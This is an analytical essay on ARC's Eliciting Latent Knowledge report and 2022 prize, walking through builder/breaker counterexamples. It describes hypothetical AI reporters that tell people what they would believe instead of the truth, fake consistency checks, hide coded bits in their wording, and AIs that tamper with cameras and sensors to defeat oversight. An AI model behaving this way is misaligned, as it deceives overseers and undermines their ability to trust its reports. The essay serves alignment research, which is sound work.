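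This repair seems incomplete. `posterior` used both the noise and the scene's ending to produce z, and the reporter still has no access to the ending. In the earlier example of the thief at the door, `prediction` gives equal probability to the lock holding and to a visible theft. If the noise is a single number, `prediction` might turn a positive number into "the lock holds" and a negative one into "the thief gets in". The footage shows the theft, so `posterior` returns "the thief gets in" whatever the noise is. But a reporter that reruns `prediction` will conclude that the lock held whenever the number is positive, so it will be wrong half the time about a scene that any viewer could label.

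The author's first reply describes the fix, which is to draw z from `posterior` and then find noise that would make `prediction` produce the same z, but the code doesn't do this.

The code has smaller errors too. The sampling function returns the noise first and z second, but the line that calls it stores them in the opposite order, as a commenter also noticed. The reporter would therefore receive z instead of the noise, and the penalty would revert to the ordinary penalty on running time. The line that times the reporter also refers to a z that its function never defines. These errors don't affect the breaker's argument, which is against the penalty described in the prose.

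### When belief is settled before the truth

If every further variable costs a lot of computation, a fast reporter will work through the predictor's variables from the start and stop as soon as it is sure enough of the answer. It may be worth a lot of effort to look for an argument that lets it stop early. (Such an argument could come from a faster, less accurate simulation.)

An honest reporter would answer "yes" once it found an argument that the diamond will be in the room. A faster reporter would answer "yes" once it found either that argument or an argument that people will *believe* the diamond is in the room. Because either argument is enough, it never stops searching later than the honest reporter and sometimes stops sooner.

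The breaker then describes a robber who tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. The robber is very competent and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. When the robber tampers with the camera, the theft is still undecided, but it is already clear that people won't believe the diamond is gone. The fast reporter answers that the diamond is safe without ever computing whether the robber took it.

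Training will favor this shortcut only if it saves time on some training scenes, and Christiano and colleagues don't describe such a scene. A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* wrote that the counterexample seemed to require tampering in the training data, and suggested a version without tampering would be cleaner.

The ELK report suggests in a footnote how the shortcut could help on correctly labelled scenes. The reporter can answer "yes" as soon as people are very unlikely to become confident that the diamond is gone. Suppose a curtain falls in front of the diamond at second 10, with a thief behind it. If guards catch the thief by second 50, they open the curtain and people confidently label the scene "yes". If the thief escapes, the curtain stays closed and people can't tell what happened, so they don't label the scene. Every labelled scene of this kind therefore has the answer "yes",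 and the shortcut gives that answer at second 10, while the honest reporter needs until second 50.

With a scene like that added, the counterexample is complete, because it gives the order of events, the rule that the bad reporter follows and a reason for training to prefer that reporter. It is less detailed than the code but doesn't need more detail, because it works for any measure of computation that increases with further reading. The Alignment Research Center later found that a similar counterexample, with "identical structure", also defeated prize entries that let the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read.

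The penalty still makes the bad reporter look for arguments about the real diamond as well as about people's beliefs, so the reporter may contain something close to the translator. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the builder knew all the shortcuts in advance, training could search for a translator that does well when combined with them. The builder could then remove the shortcuts and keep the translator. In general nobody would know the shortcuts, and Christiano and colleagues see a less than 50% chance of improving their penalties enough to make typical bad reporters work this way.

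### How many predictors would a reporter work with?

The next penalty is based on the observation that a translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If a different predictor used those variables for something else, the translator's answers would be meaningless. The human simulator only has to find the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way.

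The builder therefore penalizes a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with, on top of a penalty for complexity. Christiano and colleagues justify the logarithmic penalty on the grounds that anyone who knows how people think, and exactly how their concepts match up with the predictor's variables, already knows a lot about the predictor. The translator's parameters can then help to describe the predictor too.

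A reply to a question on *Prizes for ELK proposals* puts this in terms of bits. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the predictor, and only eight predictors work with a certain reporter. Once we have the reporter, three more bits are enough to pick out the right predictor (2³ = 8), so the reporter saves 997 bits.

Write K for the number of bits it takes to describe a reporter and N for the number of predictors it works with. The total penalty is

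K + log₂ N.

Suppose the translator takes 500 bits and works with eight predictors, while the simulator takes 100 bits but works with 2⁹⁰⁰ predictors. Adding the base-2 logarithm of the number of predictors to the bits gives 503 for the translator and 1,000 for the simulator. Training to minimize this total favors the translator, although a penalty on complexity alone would have favored the simulator.

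Nobody could run this as it stands. Christiano and colleagues say they had to fill two "big holes" by defining what it means for a reporter to work well with a predictor and estimating how many such predictors there are.

### Filling the two holes

For the definition, they have the predictor make up footage and check whether the reporter's answers about it look right to a person:

1. Draw `before` and `action` from the dataset.
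2. Have the predictor draw a z and generate its own version of `after`.
3. Have a person question the reporter about this invented footage and judge the answer, as in the baseline's code.

A low loss means that the two work well together. Call the average loss D(θ), where θ stands for the predictor's parameters.

They replace the count with a search for a simpler predictor that the reporter would also work with. For any predictor, let

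F(θ) = D(θ) + ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the squared norm, used as a measure of complexity as before. Starting from the real predictor, gradient descent looks for an alternative that makes F as small as possible. The penalty is

F(real predictor) − F(alternative) + ‖θ_reporter‖².

A reporter has a large penalty if a much simpler predictor would work just as well with it, because it then reveals little about the real predictor. Suppose the real predictor has a squared norm of 1,000 and both reporters work perfectly with it. For the simulator, the search finds an alternative predictor with a squared norm of 100, because that predictor only has to produce videos. For the translator, the best alternative has a squared norm of 997. The penalties are the differences from 1,000, which are 900 and 3. If the reporters' own squared norms are 100 and 500, the simulator's total is 900 + 100 = 1,000 and the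 translator's is 3 + 500 = 503, as in the version with bits.

Once they had written out the algorithm, Christiano and colleagues could see two ways it could fail that are unrelated to the breaker's main counterexample. The first comes from the definition, because the simplest predictor that works well with a reporter may be one that always predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will happen. People would find nothing wrong with any reporter's answers about the uneventful footage it predicts.

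Suppose this dull predictor has a squared norm of 20. The simulator's total becomes 980 + 100 = 1,080 and the translator's becomes 980 + 500 = 1,480, so training selects the simulator. To rule out the dull predictor, the builder has to add a check, which ARC hadn't defined, that the reporter's answers imply reasonable conditional probabilities, such as how likely a theft is once somebody has broken in.

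The other failure is that training rewards a reporter whenever the search finds no better predictor, even if one exists and the reporter has made it too hard to find. The ELK report notes in a footnote that the reporter could learn to make the search intractable and so lower its own loss. In the example, if gradient descent made no progress from the real predictor, F(alternative) would equal F(real predictor), and the simulator's total would fall to 100, below the translator's 503.

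In the footnote, Christiano and colleagues suggest training the alternative predictor alongside the real one, which also takes much less computation than starting a new search at every step. They add that a real algorithm would need a detailed analysis of how much the reporter helps to compress each step of gradient descent, but they didn't write that algorithm. The weakness of depending on a successful search appeared only when they replaced the original idea, a true count of predictors, with something a computer could estimate.

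The printed code also misspells the name of the alternative's parameters and puts a function's arguments in the wrong order. A sentence in the prose caused more confusion by describing a penalty for reporters that are consistent with many different reporters. One reader in the prize thread asked what it meant. Another worked out that the second "reporters" should have been "predictors", and ARC agreed.

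### A reporter that recognizes its predictor

The breaker's main counterexample is a human simulator that stores a description of one predictor. It answers as an ordinary simulator would when attached to that predictor, and gives nonsensical answers when attached to any other. It works with only one predictor, so log₂ N is zero. It also needs little extra time, because one random spot check before each answer is enough to make it fail with the wrong predictor.

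Only the memory adds substantially to the description length. In the earlier example, the simulator takes 100 bits and the predictor 1,000, so the memorizing reporter takes 1,100 bits and the translator is favored at 503. If the predictor took only 200 bits, the memorizing reporter would take 300 and be favored instead.

The breaker therefore needs a predictor with a short description but so many variables that translating it is complicated. This is possible if the predictor applies a few rules over and over, as a physics simulation applies the same laws to every atom. The concrete example is the Game of Life, which has simple rules and can have any number of cells.

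A good predictor, however, also has to know what the world contains, including people and their psychology, so it is hard to see how its description could be shorter than a human's model of the world. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the predictor might start from simpler conditions out of which humans evolve. They also argue that both reporters describe how people answer questions, so both help equally to compress the part of the predictor that deals with people, and the choice between them would depend on the rest of the predictor. They doubt that this complication can save the penalty, but write that the question "isn't completely settled". *Prizes for ELK proposals* nevertheless told entrants to assume that the predictor's description can be arbitrarily simpler than the human's Bayes net.

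Under the formula with F, the breaker may not need the memory at all. F can't be negative, so the difference between the real predictor and its alternative can't exceed F(real predictor). If the real predictor works perfectly with the simulator and has a squared norm of 200, an ordinary simulator's total is at most 200 + 100 = 300. This is less than the translator's squared norm alone, which is 500.

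The memory matters if the builder tries to fix this by increasing the weight on the count. Suppose the predictor takes 200 bits, the ordinary simulator works with 2¹⁸⁰ predictors, and the builder triples the weight on log₂ N.

| Reporter | Bits to describe it | log₂ N | Total with normal weight | Total with triple weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 500 | 3 | 503 | 509 |
| Human simulator | 100 | 180 | 280 | 640 |
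| Memorizing simulator | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The extra weight defeats the ordinary simulator but not the memorizing one. Christiano and colleagues say elsewhere in the ELK report that the two penalties must have equal weight, which makes sense if both count bits of the same description.

This counterexample is about as precise as the algorithm it is meant to defeat. A programmer could write the bad reporter in a few lines, given a human simulator and a description of the predictor. The counterexample needs a small change because the reporter in ARC's code receives only the question and z, and can't inspect the predictor directly. The reporter could instead check whether z obeys the expected rules at a randomly chosen place, which is easy if z records a history of the Game of Life.

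Two entrants in the 2022 prize proposed fixing this by also penalizing any reporter that could easily be turned into one that works with many predictors, for example by deleting the check. The Alignment Research Center answered with a scrambled version of the memorizing reporter, in which removing the check would be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch. It assumed that the scrambled version would still be simpler than the translator. This answer is less exact because nobody specified how the scrambling would work, but cryptographers widely consider even very strong forms of scrambling plausible.

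### Comparing answers across scenes

The human simulator's answers may each look fine, but people could still notice something odd when they compare many of them. Suppose two scenes have nearly identical actions and footage, and the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions the tampering only where people could see it is probably a human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues hoped that such comparisons would make dishonesty difficult, because answering honestly might be the easiest way to stay consistent. A bad reporter doesn't know which other scenes people will compare with the present one, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. They liken this to questioning two witnesses who can't communicate, so each must give a story that fits whatever the other has said.

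The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose something to ask about, such as where the diamond is, and list the possible answers.
2. Many times over, draw a situation and an action, have `prediction` produce z, and ask the reporter which answer fits best.
3. Turn the counts into a probability for each answer.
4. Have a person judge how implausible those probabilities are, and use that judgment as the penalty.

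The code for steps 2 and 3 gives `prediction` the later footage instead of the action, and it adds up the names of the answers instead of their counts. Both errors are easy to fix. Steps 1 and 4 determine what counts as inconsistent, but their functions are either missing or contain only a comment, which is a harder problem.

### Strange correlations

In one worked example of what a person might look for, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault prevents it. Over some set of scenes, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

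Some actions have an innocent-looking property, X. For example, the SmartVault might keep reading the same location in memory, which can corrupt nearby memory and be a first step towards taking over the camera. The predictor has learned this and assigns a 49% chance of tampering when X holds. People can recognize X but don't know that it matters, so they still estimate 1%.

When X holds, the predictor gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe, while people would give it 2%. The human simulator takes its videos from the predictor, so the diamond also looks safe in about half of them. But it explains each video as a person would. A person would consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely explanations, and would have no reason to suppose that both happened.

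The simulator's figures are the probabilities a person would assign after seeing a safe-looking video, multiplied by the predictor's 50% chance of such a video. A person would put the chance of tampering at 0.01/0.0199, or about 50%, where 0.0199 is the chance that at least one of two independent 1% events happens. They would put the chance that both happened at 0.0001/0.0199, or about 0.5%.

| When X holds | Direct translator | Human simulator |
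|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| The diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the events were independent | 0.49% | 6.3% |

The translator treats the two events as independent. In the simulator's answers, they happen together about 1/25 as often as they would by chance. A penalty on such negative correlations would therefore favor the translator.

Christiano and colleagues give a 0.5% chance of both events under the simulator, where the table has 0.25%. Their figure is the chance of both *given* that the diamond looks safe. By the method in their footnote, they should have multiplied it by 50%. The mistake doesn't weaken their argument, since the correct figure makes the correlation slightly more negative.

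Another footnote contains a more serious error. According to the footnote, the two events might not really be independent, but the simulator will always imply a larger negative correlation than the translator whenever people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. A reader in the prize thread objected that the simulator's answers depend only on what people believe and how often the diamond looks safe, not on how the events are really related.

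One can easily construct a case that supports the objection. Suppose that when X holds, the SmartVault either tampers or defends the diamond, each with a 25% chance, and never does both. The diamond still looks safe 50% of the time, so the simulator gives the same answers as before, including a 0.25% chance of both. The translator truthfully gives 0%. The translator's answers are therefore more negatively correlated, so it gets the larger penalty.

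An ARC author agreed that such cases exist but expected them to be rare. The author argued that real correlations should be more positive than people expect about as often as they are more negative, so the differences should average out over many checks. This satisfied the reader. The defense is reasonable, but it replaces "always" with a claim about averages, which depend on which properties the builder checks.

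If people *overestimate* how often the diamond will look safe, the simulator's answers tend to show a positive correlation instead. The builder therefore has to work out which sign to penalize for each X. For this, the algorithm can estimate the probabilities of all 16 combinations of four facts: whether X holds, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe.

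### Can a reporter fake consistency?

The breaker responds with a reporter that accounts for the checks. It starts with the human simulator's answers and looks for cases where those answers would show a suspicious correlation between two facts Y and Z when X holds. It estimates the likely sign of the correlation, then changes its answers about Y and Z to push the correlation the other way without contradicting the video. It repeats this for enough combinations of X, Y and Z to lower the penalty.

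It is easy to construct such a reporter for the single check above. When X holds and the diamond looks safe, the reporter can report both events in 17.2% of scenes, tampering alone in 41.4% and a successful defense alone in 41.4%. Over all scenes where X holds, it reports each event 29.3% of the time and both 8.6% of the time. Since 0.293 × 0.293 is about 0.086, the two reports are uncorrelated. But the reporter calls the diamond safe in 59% of the safe-looking scenes, while according to the predictor it is safe in only 2% of them.

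This shows that cheating is possible against one check, not against every check a person might think of. Christiano and colleagues call their description a rough sketch. They write that before concluding that the penalty fails, they would want to specify both the checks and the cheating algorithm precisely, then verify that the algorithm achieves a low loss. Their general reason for expecting some way to cheat is that otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, whereas people usually also need a preference for simple explanations to choose between several consistent stories.

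Cheating also has to take less computation than translation. To work out the sign of a correlation, the bad reporter needs to know where people's expectations are wrong, and running the whole predictor to find out would be slow. The breaker therefore imagines a model of intermediate size. If the human's Bayes net has size N, this model has size 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. If computation is proportional to size, running the intermediate model 1,000 times would take 2,000N, while a translator that read only a millionth of the predictor would still take 1,000,000N.

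A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* doubted that so small a model would help the bad reporter enough. The model might account for the trick with repeated memory reads, but a stronger AI would also use tricks that the model doesn't account for, and the bad reporter would fail any check that involved them. The builder could then increase the weight on consistency until training favored the translator. ARC replied that the largest errors in people's expectations are probably also the easiest for a slightly better model to find. It added that too much weight on consistency could backfire, because the translator would fail checks based on correlations that people are wrong about.

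The commenter then asked whether ARC would still have a counterexample if some check always gave the translator the lowest expected penalty. The ARC researcher replied that it wouldn't be clear, but suspected that the counterexample could be extended, though this might require more concrete details of how a reporter would defeat the check. Here the breaker couldn't finish the argument until the builder had specified the check.

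ARC left the general definition of consistency open because it didn't think this was the bottleneck. Even with a simple check that an honest reporter passed perfectly, ARC wouldn't have known how to turn the check into an algorithm that solves ELK. In its simplest form, consistency means that the reporter's answers match conditional probabilities that people are confident about, such as the chance that a block stays where it is from one moment to the next. A general definition would have to tolerate people's mistakes without becoming trivial, and specify which scenes the probabilities are averaged over. It might also turn out that consistency shouldn't be about probabilities at all.

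That is a sensible way to allocate research time, but it leaves this round of the game without a winner. The memorizing reporter is as exact as the algorithm it defeats, and the story of the undecided robber is exact enough to defeat any version of the downstream penalty in which the penalty grows as the reporter reads further. But the cheating strategy is a sketch, and the central function of the algorithm it targets hasn't been specified. Christiano and colleagues describe their argument against the inconsistency penalty as "very far from watertight", and think it quite possible that some check would give the translator a large computational advantage. When a reader of the prize announcement asked for further articles on the idea, ARC answered that it hadn't written any but definitely considered it promising.

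## How did the ELK prize apply the requirement, and where did entrants dispute it?

In January and February 2022, ARC let the public take the builder's side of the game. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described. The strategy only had to force the breaker to assume something new about the test case, not solve the whole problem, and any entry that did this would earn $5,000. The top prize was for an idea that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC planned to pay amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew, and for entries that came with a new counterexample or clarified part of the problem.

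### What an entry had to contain

The guidance for entrants allowed them to submit a very vague idea if they included a new counterexample showing why the whole category fails. Without a counterexample, the entry had to be precise enough for ARC to see how to implement it "without wondering if that's really what you meant". Entrants could also describe a broad idea and add one specific instance, as long as ARC could understand the instance precisely.

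An entrant who defeats the whole category has already done the breaker's job. Rohin Shah, who had earlier struggled to say how concrete a failure story must be, contributed this way. He spent about five hours on the ELK report and another hour on a proposal about sensors and a counterexample to it. He said neither was very clean, and Christiano later clarified both.

Entrants could also email ARC a rough outline. ARC listed possible replies, including "This qualifies", "This definitely doesn't qualify", and a statement that it couldn't easily understand the proposal. An entry could therefore fail for being unclear before anyone looked for a counterexample.

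Regularizers had a requirement of their own. The entrant should have at least one concrete case in mind that has all the listed counterexample features, and should confirm that the regularizer prefers the direct translator there. If P is the penalty and F is the set of worlds with all the features, the entrant needs

∃w ∈ F such that P(translator) < P(simulator) in w.

This is much weaker than the standard for a solution, which must work in every plausible world. But it rules out entrants who have only a feeling that honesty ought to be simpler. The features describe worlds where the earlier strategies fail, so even one such case is hard to find.

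| Feature of the test case | Strategy it mainly defeats |
|---|---|
| Translating between the two Bayes nets can be arbitrarily complex | penalizing complexity |
| The human's net is simpler than the predictor's, by any margin | penalizing complexity |
| The predictor's net is arbitrarily large, and each human variable depends on a fixed fraction of it | penalizing computation time |
| Inference in the human's net is easy | penalizing computation time |
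| The model can predict what people will believe before it knows the truth | penalizing "downstream" variables |
| The predictor has a short description, simpler than the human's net | penalizing reporters that work with many predictors |
| Some tampering looks normal to people although the predictor foresees it | relying on people to notice |
| After tampering, no further action reveals it | running experiments afterwards |
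| Some hidden tampering has nothing recognizable in common with visible tampering | comparing it with visible tampering |

An entrant could also argue that some of these features are impossible or contradict one another. ARC discouraged entries that only improve the training data. It suspected that a solution must penalize something about the model's structure, and said it would hold purely behavioral ideas to a higher standard.

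ARC acknowledged that the rules "aren't fully precise" and said it would award prizes at its discretion.

### The results

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged the entries in two batches. According to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first batch contained 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and earned $70,000. The largest award was $20,000, to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he was on ARC's board and couldn't accept the money.

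The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches it had also considered.

### Where an honorable mention became a prize

The largest family of winning entries to ARC's prize proposed training a second AI to do some task using the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter if those answers help. In the most common version, the task is to guess the predictor's internal activations. A human simulator's answers contain only what a person would infer from the video, so an honest reporter's answers should help more.

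The breaker first replies that the reporter can hide a code in its wording. If there are eight natural ways to say that the diamond is in the room, the choice between them carries three bits. A hundred such answers could give the second AI 300 bits about the predictor without being any more truthful. ARC thought channels like this are essentially always available, so the breaker hadn't assumed anything substantial. Entries that failed this way got an honorable mention.

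Other entrants closed the channel by removing variation in wording or allowing only a few possible answers. They also added consistency checks, so the reporter couldn't make up unrelated answers wherever people were unsure. To break these versions, the breaker has to assume a world in which the reporter can efficiently hide information in its choice of a plausible story. For example, the video doesn't determine what is happening on the dark side of the moon, so a reporter could use its answers about that as a code. An entrant can easily ban irrelevant questions, but the video also leaves open relevant ones, such as whether someone tampered with the camera. ARC considered the breaker's extra assumption substantial and awarded prizes.

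Both versions had the same central idea, and neither solved ELK, but the more specific one had enough detail that it couldn't be dismissed with a generic objection.

### How specific were the other winners?

ARC listed only Marks's entry under continuity, the idea that a reporter's answers shouldn't change much when the world changes only a little. Suppose a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond in place. The screen takes 1 second to go up on the first attempt, 0.5 on the second, and 0.25 on the third. By the tenth attempt it takes about 0.002 seconds, so it goes up between two frames. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe".

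One version of the penalty grows with the difference between the reporter's answers r(z₁) and r(z₂) for pairs of scenes whose internal states z₁ and z₂ are close together. The breaker describes a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the text but can reverse its meaning, so the direct translator's answers change abruptly more often than the simulator's.

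The builder could measure closeness differently, perhaps by how similarly two scenes develop over time. But a small change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later. ARC wrote that one might hope for a definition of continuity that avoids these problems, but that it hadn't found one. It broke several versions of the idea but did not rule out the general approach. The largest first-round award apparently went to an approach whose central term nobody could define well enough, though Marks's entry may have been more exact than ARC's summary.

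Three winning entries proposed training a sequence of reporters. The builder trains gradually stronger predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N and a reporter R_k for each M_k. Training penalizes the complexity of the change from R_k to R_{k+1} instead of the complexity of the final reporter. The first predictor is simple enough that direct translation should be the easiest way to answer questions.

Suppose each small improvement in the predictor requires 1 million new parameters in the translator, while a human simulator takes 10 million in total. After 30 steps the translator has grown by 30 million parameters, so an ordinary complexity penalty would favor the simulator. But at each step, updating the translator requires 1 million new parameters and replacing it with the simulator requires 10 million, so training keeps the translator.

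The breaker answers that the predictor may discover a completely different way to predict. In the Game of Life, it might stop tracking individual cells and start tracking whole moving shapes. It can introduce the new method gradually by averaging the new forecasts with the old ones, giving the new ones very little weight at first. The translator can't be extended gradually, because even a method with a weight of 0.1% needs a full translation. If that translation takes 40 million parameters, adding a human simulator for the new method takes fewer. Whether the finished reporter is honest may then depend on how the predictor happens to represent a fact.

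The entrants didn't need to say how they would measure the size of a change. ARC's argument applies to any measure under which a new translation is a larger change than a simulator.

The breaker had to do more work against proposals that compress the predictor's state. In these proposals, another model reduces the state to a short summary Z, which must be enough to answer a large set of questions S but not enough to reconstruct the video. The reporter receives only Z, so it should have difficulty working out what people would believe. ARC itself specified one version so that it had something concrete to attack.

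The bad compressor works out how likely a person would consider each possible set of answers to S, then gives the likelier sets shorter codes. If there are four possible sets with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codes take 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The summary contains only answers to S, so it is very short and reveals little else about the video, but it copies the human simulator's mistakes. Listing every set of answers would be infeasible, since 50 yes-or-no questions have about 1.1 quadrillion possible sets. ARC conceded that it wasn't clear whether the counterexample was computationally feasible. It had to assume that an approximation exists that takes little compute, and the entries won because that assumption was new.

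Abram Demski's winning entry came closest to a procedure:

1. Choose a scene, a question and a different answer to that question.
2. Find the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
3. Recompute everything downstream of the change.
4. Ask the reporter other questions, and have a person judge whether its answers are plausible.

The word "smallest" still needs a definition. ARC defined the smallest change as the one that alters the fewest activations, and described a reporter that checks one fixed part of the predictor's state. While that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If someone has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "imagine that the camera is off", and answers as a person imagining that would. Altering this one part is a very small change, so step 2 selects it and the reporter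 passes every check. ARC wrote that it didn't think any other definition would work either, but it demonstrated the failure for only this one, so an entrant with another definition in mind could reasonably have asked ARC to show that it failed too.

### The missing digital neuroscientists

Karnofsky tested the requirement most directly. He had sent ARC two proposals that he called "hand-wavy", and ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered them. He posted the proposals under the prize announcement so that ARC could explain why.

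One of them adds a term to the predictor's loss that rewards it for using human concepts. In a cartoonish version, the AI would score higher if people doing "digital neuroscience" on it had an easier time and found more interesting things. The other has the AI build a much smaller model to do the same prediction and reporting tasks. A human simulator's imitation of a person might be hard to fit into such a small model. Karnofsky suggested that it might instead be easy, and the listed features support him because they allow the human's Bayes net to be far simpler than the translation.

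One of the two objections in the replies about digital neuroscience was that the most accurate predictor might use concepts that people can't understand. Forcing it to use human concepts could then make it perform worse than the unaligned benchmark.

Karnofsky asked why this wouldn't defeat every proposal, since they all push training away from a simulator that needs little compute and towards a translator that needs much more. The answer was that most proposals change only the reporter. If training takes 100 units of compute for the predictor and 10 for the reporter, doubling the reporter's share raises the total from 110 to 120. There is no such limit on the damage from restricting how the predictor computes its predictions.

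The objection about precision came from a reply presumably written by Christiano, since it agrees with "Ajeya and Mark", his co-authors on the ELK report. He said that a lot depends on the term. If it just rewards interesting findings, the model will grow neurons designed to look interesting. The builder would want those neurons to play a real part in the computation, but nobody had a good way to define that. He allowed that the proposal might work if the digital neuroscientists were good enough, but then it would depend mostly on future progress in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks). He thought any version that people could define concretely today would be easy to break. If the proposal relied on the neuroscientists to think of something clever, the counterexample would be a case where they failed to do so.

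Excluding ideas whose key part nobody has invented yet seems fair, even though ARC had been willing to reason about AI assistants that nobody knew how to train. In that case, the breaker granted ideal assistants and still won. Here, granting ideal neuroscientists might let the builder win, so the outcome depends on the missing part. If ARC had accepted a proposal without that part, an entrant could also have won by proposing to use whatever solution researchers eventually find.

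The objection still has some force. Christiano showed how one crude version fails but only predicted that the others would. A promising research direction can go years without a concrete version. A contest for training strategies has no good way to reward such a direction, so losing the contest is weak evidence against it.

Christiano's reply also offers the builder a better approach. He wrote that the builder would basically have to show that for any alien model, there is a human-comprehensible one with similar complexity and the same behavior. A builder could argue for that claim before inventing a method for finding the comprehensible model, and a breaker could attack it by describing an alien model with no such counterpart. It seems reasonable to ask a builder to state, at a minimum, what an uninvented part must achieve and why that is possible.

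### When the entrant wants more detail from ARC

Some entrants thought ARC itself was too vague. One pseudonymous entrant, who published a submission and an account of the experience as *Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?*, complained that after enough examples it was no longer clear which assumptions were allowed, and that the formal problem statement also lacked detail. The entrant asked whether the loss function could be random, whether people could assume that reading the AI's state doesn't alter it, and whether they could assume anything at all about its architecture. The entrant argued that someone has to specify what kind of AI the strategy must handle, because otherwise a critic can always dismiss a solution.

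A commenter asked a similar question about architecture under the prize announcement. The reply was that a strategy should work for approximately any architecture, but that one that worked only for transformers, the design behind most large language models, would still be interesting. This answered the question, but entrants had to find it in a long comment thread.

The entrant's own proposal was also imprecise. It reduced the vault to three yes-or-no facts: what people observe, a secret that only the AI can read, and the AI's answer. It argued that training data limited to what people observe can't guarantee the right answer when the secret matters. ARC would agree, since this is why it turned to regularizers. The entrant then suggested sabotaging some of the hardware's calculations during training, as a penalty on how the AI computes its answers. The submission needed the concrete case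 that ARC's guidance asks for, because it doesn't say which calculations to sabotage or why this would hurt a human simulator more than a translator.

ARC sent short comments on the entrant's experience of the problem but none on the analysis, and didn't answer a follow-up. The entrant took this graciously and wondered whether the work was too mistaken to be worth a reply.

### Who has to give the example?

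The dispute over hypothetical sensors concerned both precision and the burden of proof. In this proposal, the builder installs randomly chosen sensors and trains a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. People can then ask what many other sensors would show, including ones they never built.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* raises two worries. The first is that every description in training matches a real sensor, so a model given a description of one that doesn't exist might conclude only that something odd is going on with the data. The second is that some tampering might fool every possible sensor. For instance, the AI could secretly build tiny machines that replace the objects in the room with fakes and simulate the result of almost any experiment. ARC adds that the builder has to show that a concern like this is impossible.

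One winner of an early award posted a rebuttal arguing that another AI could write step-by-step instructions for building each sensor, and that the predictor would treat the construction as part of the scene. The winner bet that the range of possible sensors is large but finite, because signals differ in only a few ways, such as type, strength and wavelength. A further AI would pick the readings most likely to make people reject a plan and explain them in under five pages. Some tiny sensor should detect the tiny machines before they are all active. The winner wanted a specific example if the breaker still believed that no small set of futuristic sensors would reveal the problem.

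The winner was entitled to ask for details, since the breaker must provide them on request. The detailed instructions also improve the proposal, because they tell the predictor how the sensor came to exist. But the rebuttal doesn't really answer ARC's more realistic case, in which the AI searches for sensors and tampers with any it finds. If the AI would also have found the hypothetical sensor, the correct prediction for that sensor may be a faked reading. And even if the list of sensors is finite, that doesn't show that one of them would catch every kind of tampering.

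ARC was more exact about a related strategy, which treats a situation as suspicious if a short series of actions can reveal tampering. Suppose that when an AI spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering, exposing it takes N steps. A simple attempt that takes 200 steps can then be exposed in 10. ARC says that after 1,100 steps of tampering, exposure takes 100, which is longer than tampering from scratch would take. This is wrong under its own formula, because any tampering takes at least 100 steps and the simple attempt takes 200. The argument does work after 3,100 steps, when exposure takes 300 and the most thoroughly corrupted vault therefore looks safer than an untouched one. Because ARC stated the formula, readers can find and correct the error.

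### Disputes that more detail wouldn't settle

Another entrant's proposal was quite specific, but a one-sentence reply defeated it. In the proposal, the reporter sees a scene and a label that is deliberately wrong about 10% of the time. It earns a reward for agreeing with a correct label, a bigger reward for correcting a wrong one, and a severe penalty for any false answer. The people who check it start out weak and gradually become stronger.

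The breaker suggested a reporter that answers as the strongest human evaluator would. The entrant objected that the reporter never sees that evaluator's labels, so it couldn't learn to imitate them. The reply was that in a worst-case game the breaker can suppose that gradient descent finds this imitation more easily than direct translation. It compared training to drawing reporters at random from a giant barrel and keeping the first with a perfect score. The builder then has to argue that training would definitely not keep the imitator. The entrant had specified the rewards well enough, and the disagreement was about which side had the burden of proof.

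The limit on computation caused a similar argument. One reader asked whether ARC would consider ELK solved if computation were unlimited, since the counterexample to AI assistants relies on people running out of it. Someone replying for ARC guessed that assistants still wouldn't be enough, at least without a lot more work, though the counterexamples would be stranger and less obvious. Relying on scaled-up human deliberation would probably require solving the entire alignment problem along the way.

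Another reader asked for any strategy that ARC thought would work but with an unacceptable drawback. The answer was to train an AI to predict what people would predict instead of what will happen, which gives up superhuman ability. ARC didn't know of a solution that kept that ability and was "merely very computationally expensive", and would have regarded one as major progress.

This is a fair complaint about presentation. A reader of the ELK report could easily conclude that the only problem with the assistants was the resources they needed, but ARC had further doubts that it hadn't turned into a clean counterexample. By the standard ARC set for everyone else, there was no counterexample to the unlimited version of that strategy, but it was also too vague to count as a solution.

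### Was the judging fair?

Entrants had to address more counterexamples as the contest went on, so the same proposal could qualify in early January and fail in February. ARC gave retroactive awards for four earlier proposals: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. It then added the relevant counterexamples to the list that other entrants had to address. If several people submitted a similar idea, ARC could also post the idea with a counterexample in the comments, and later entries had to address that too.

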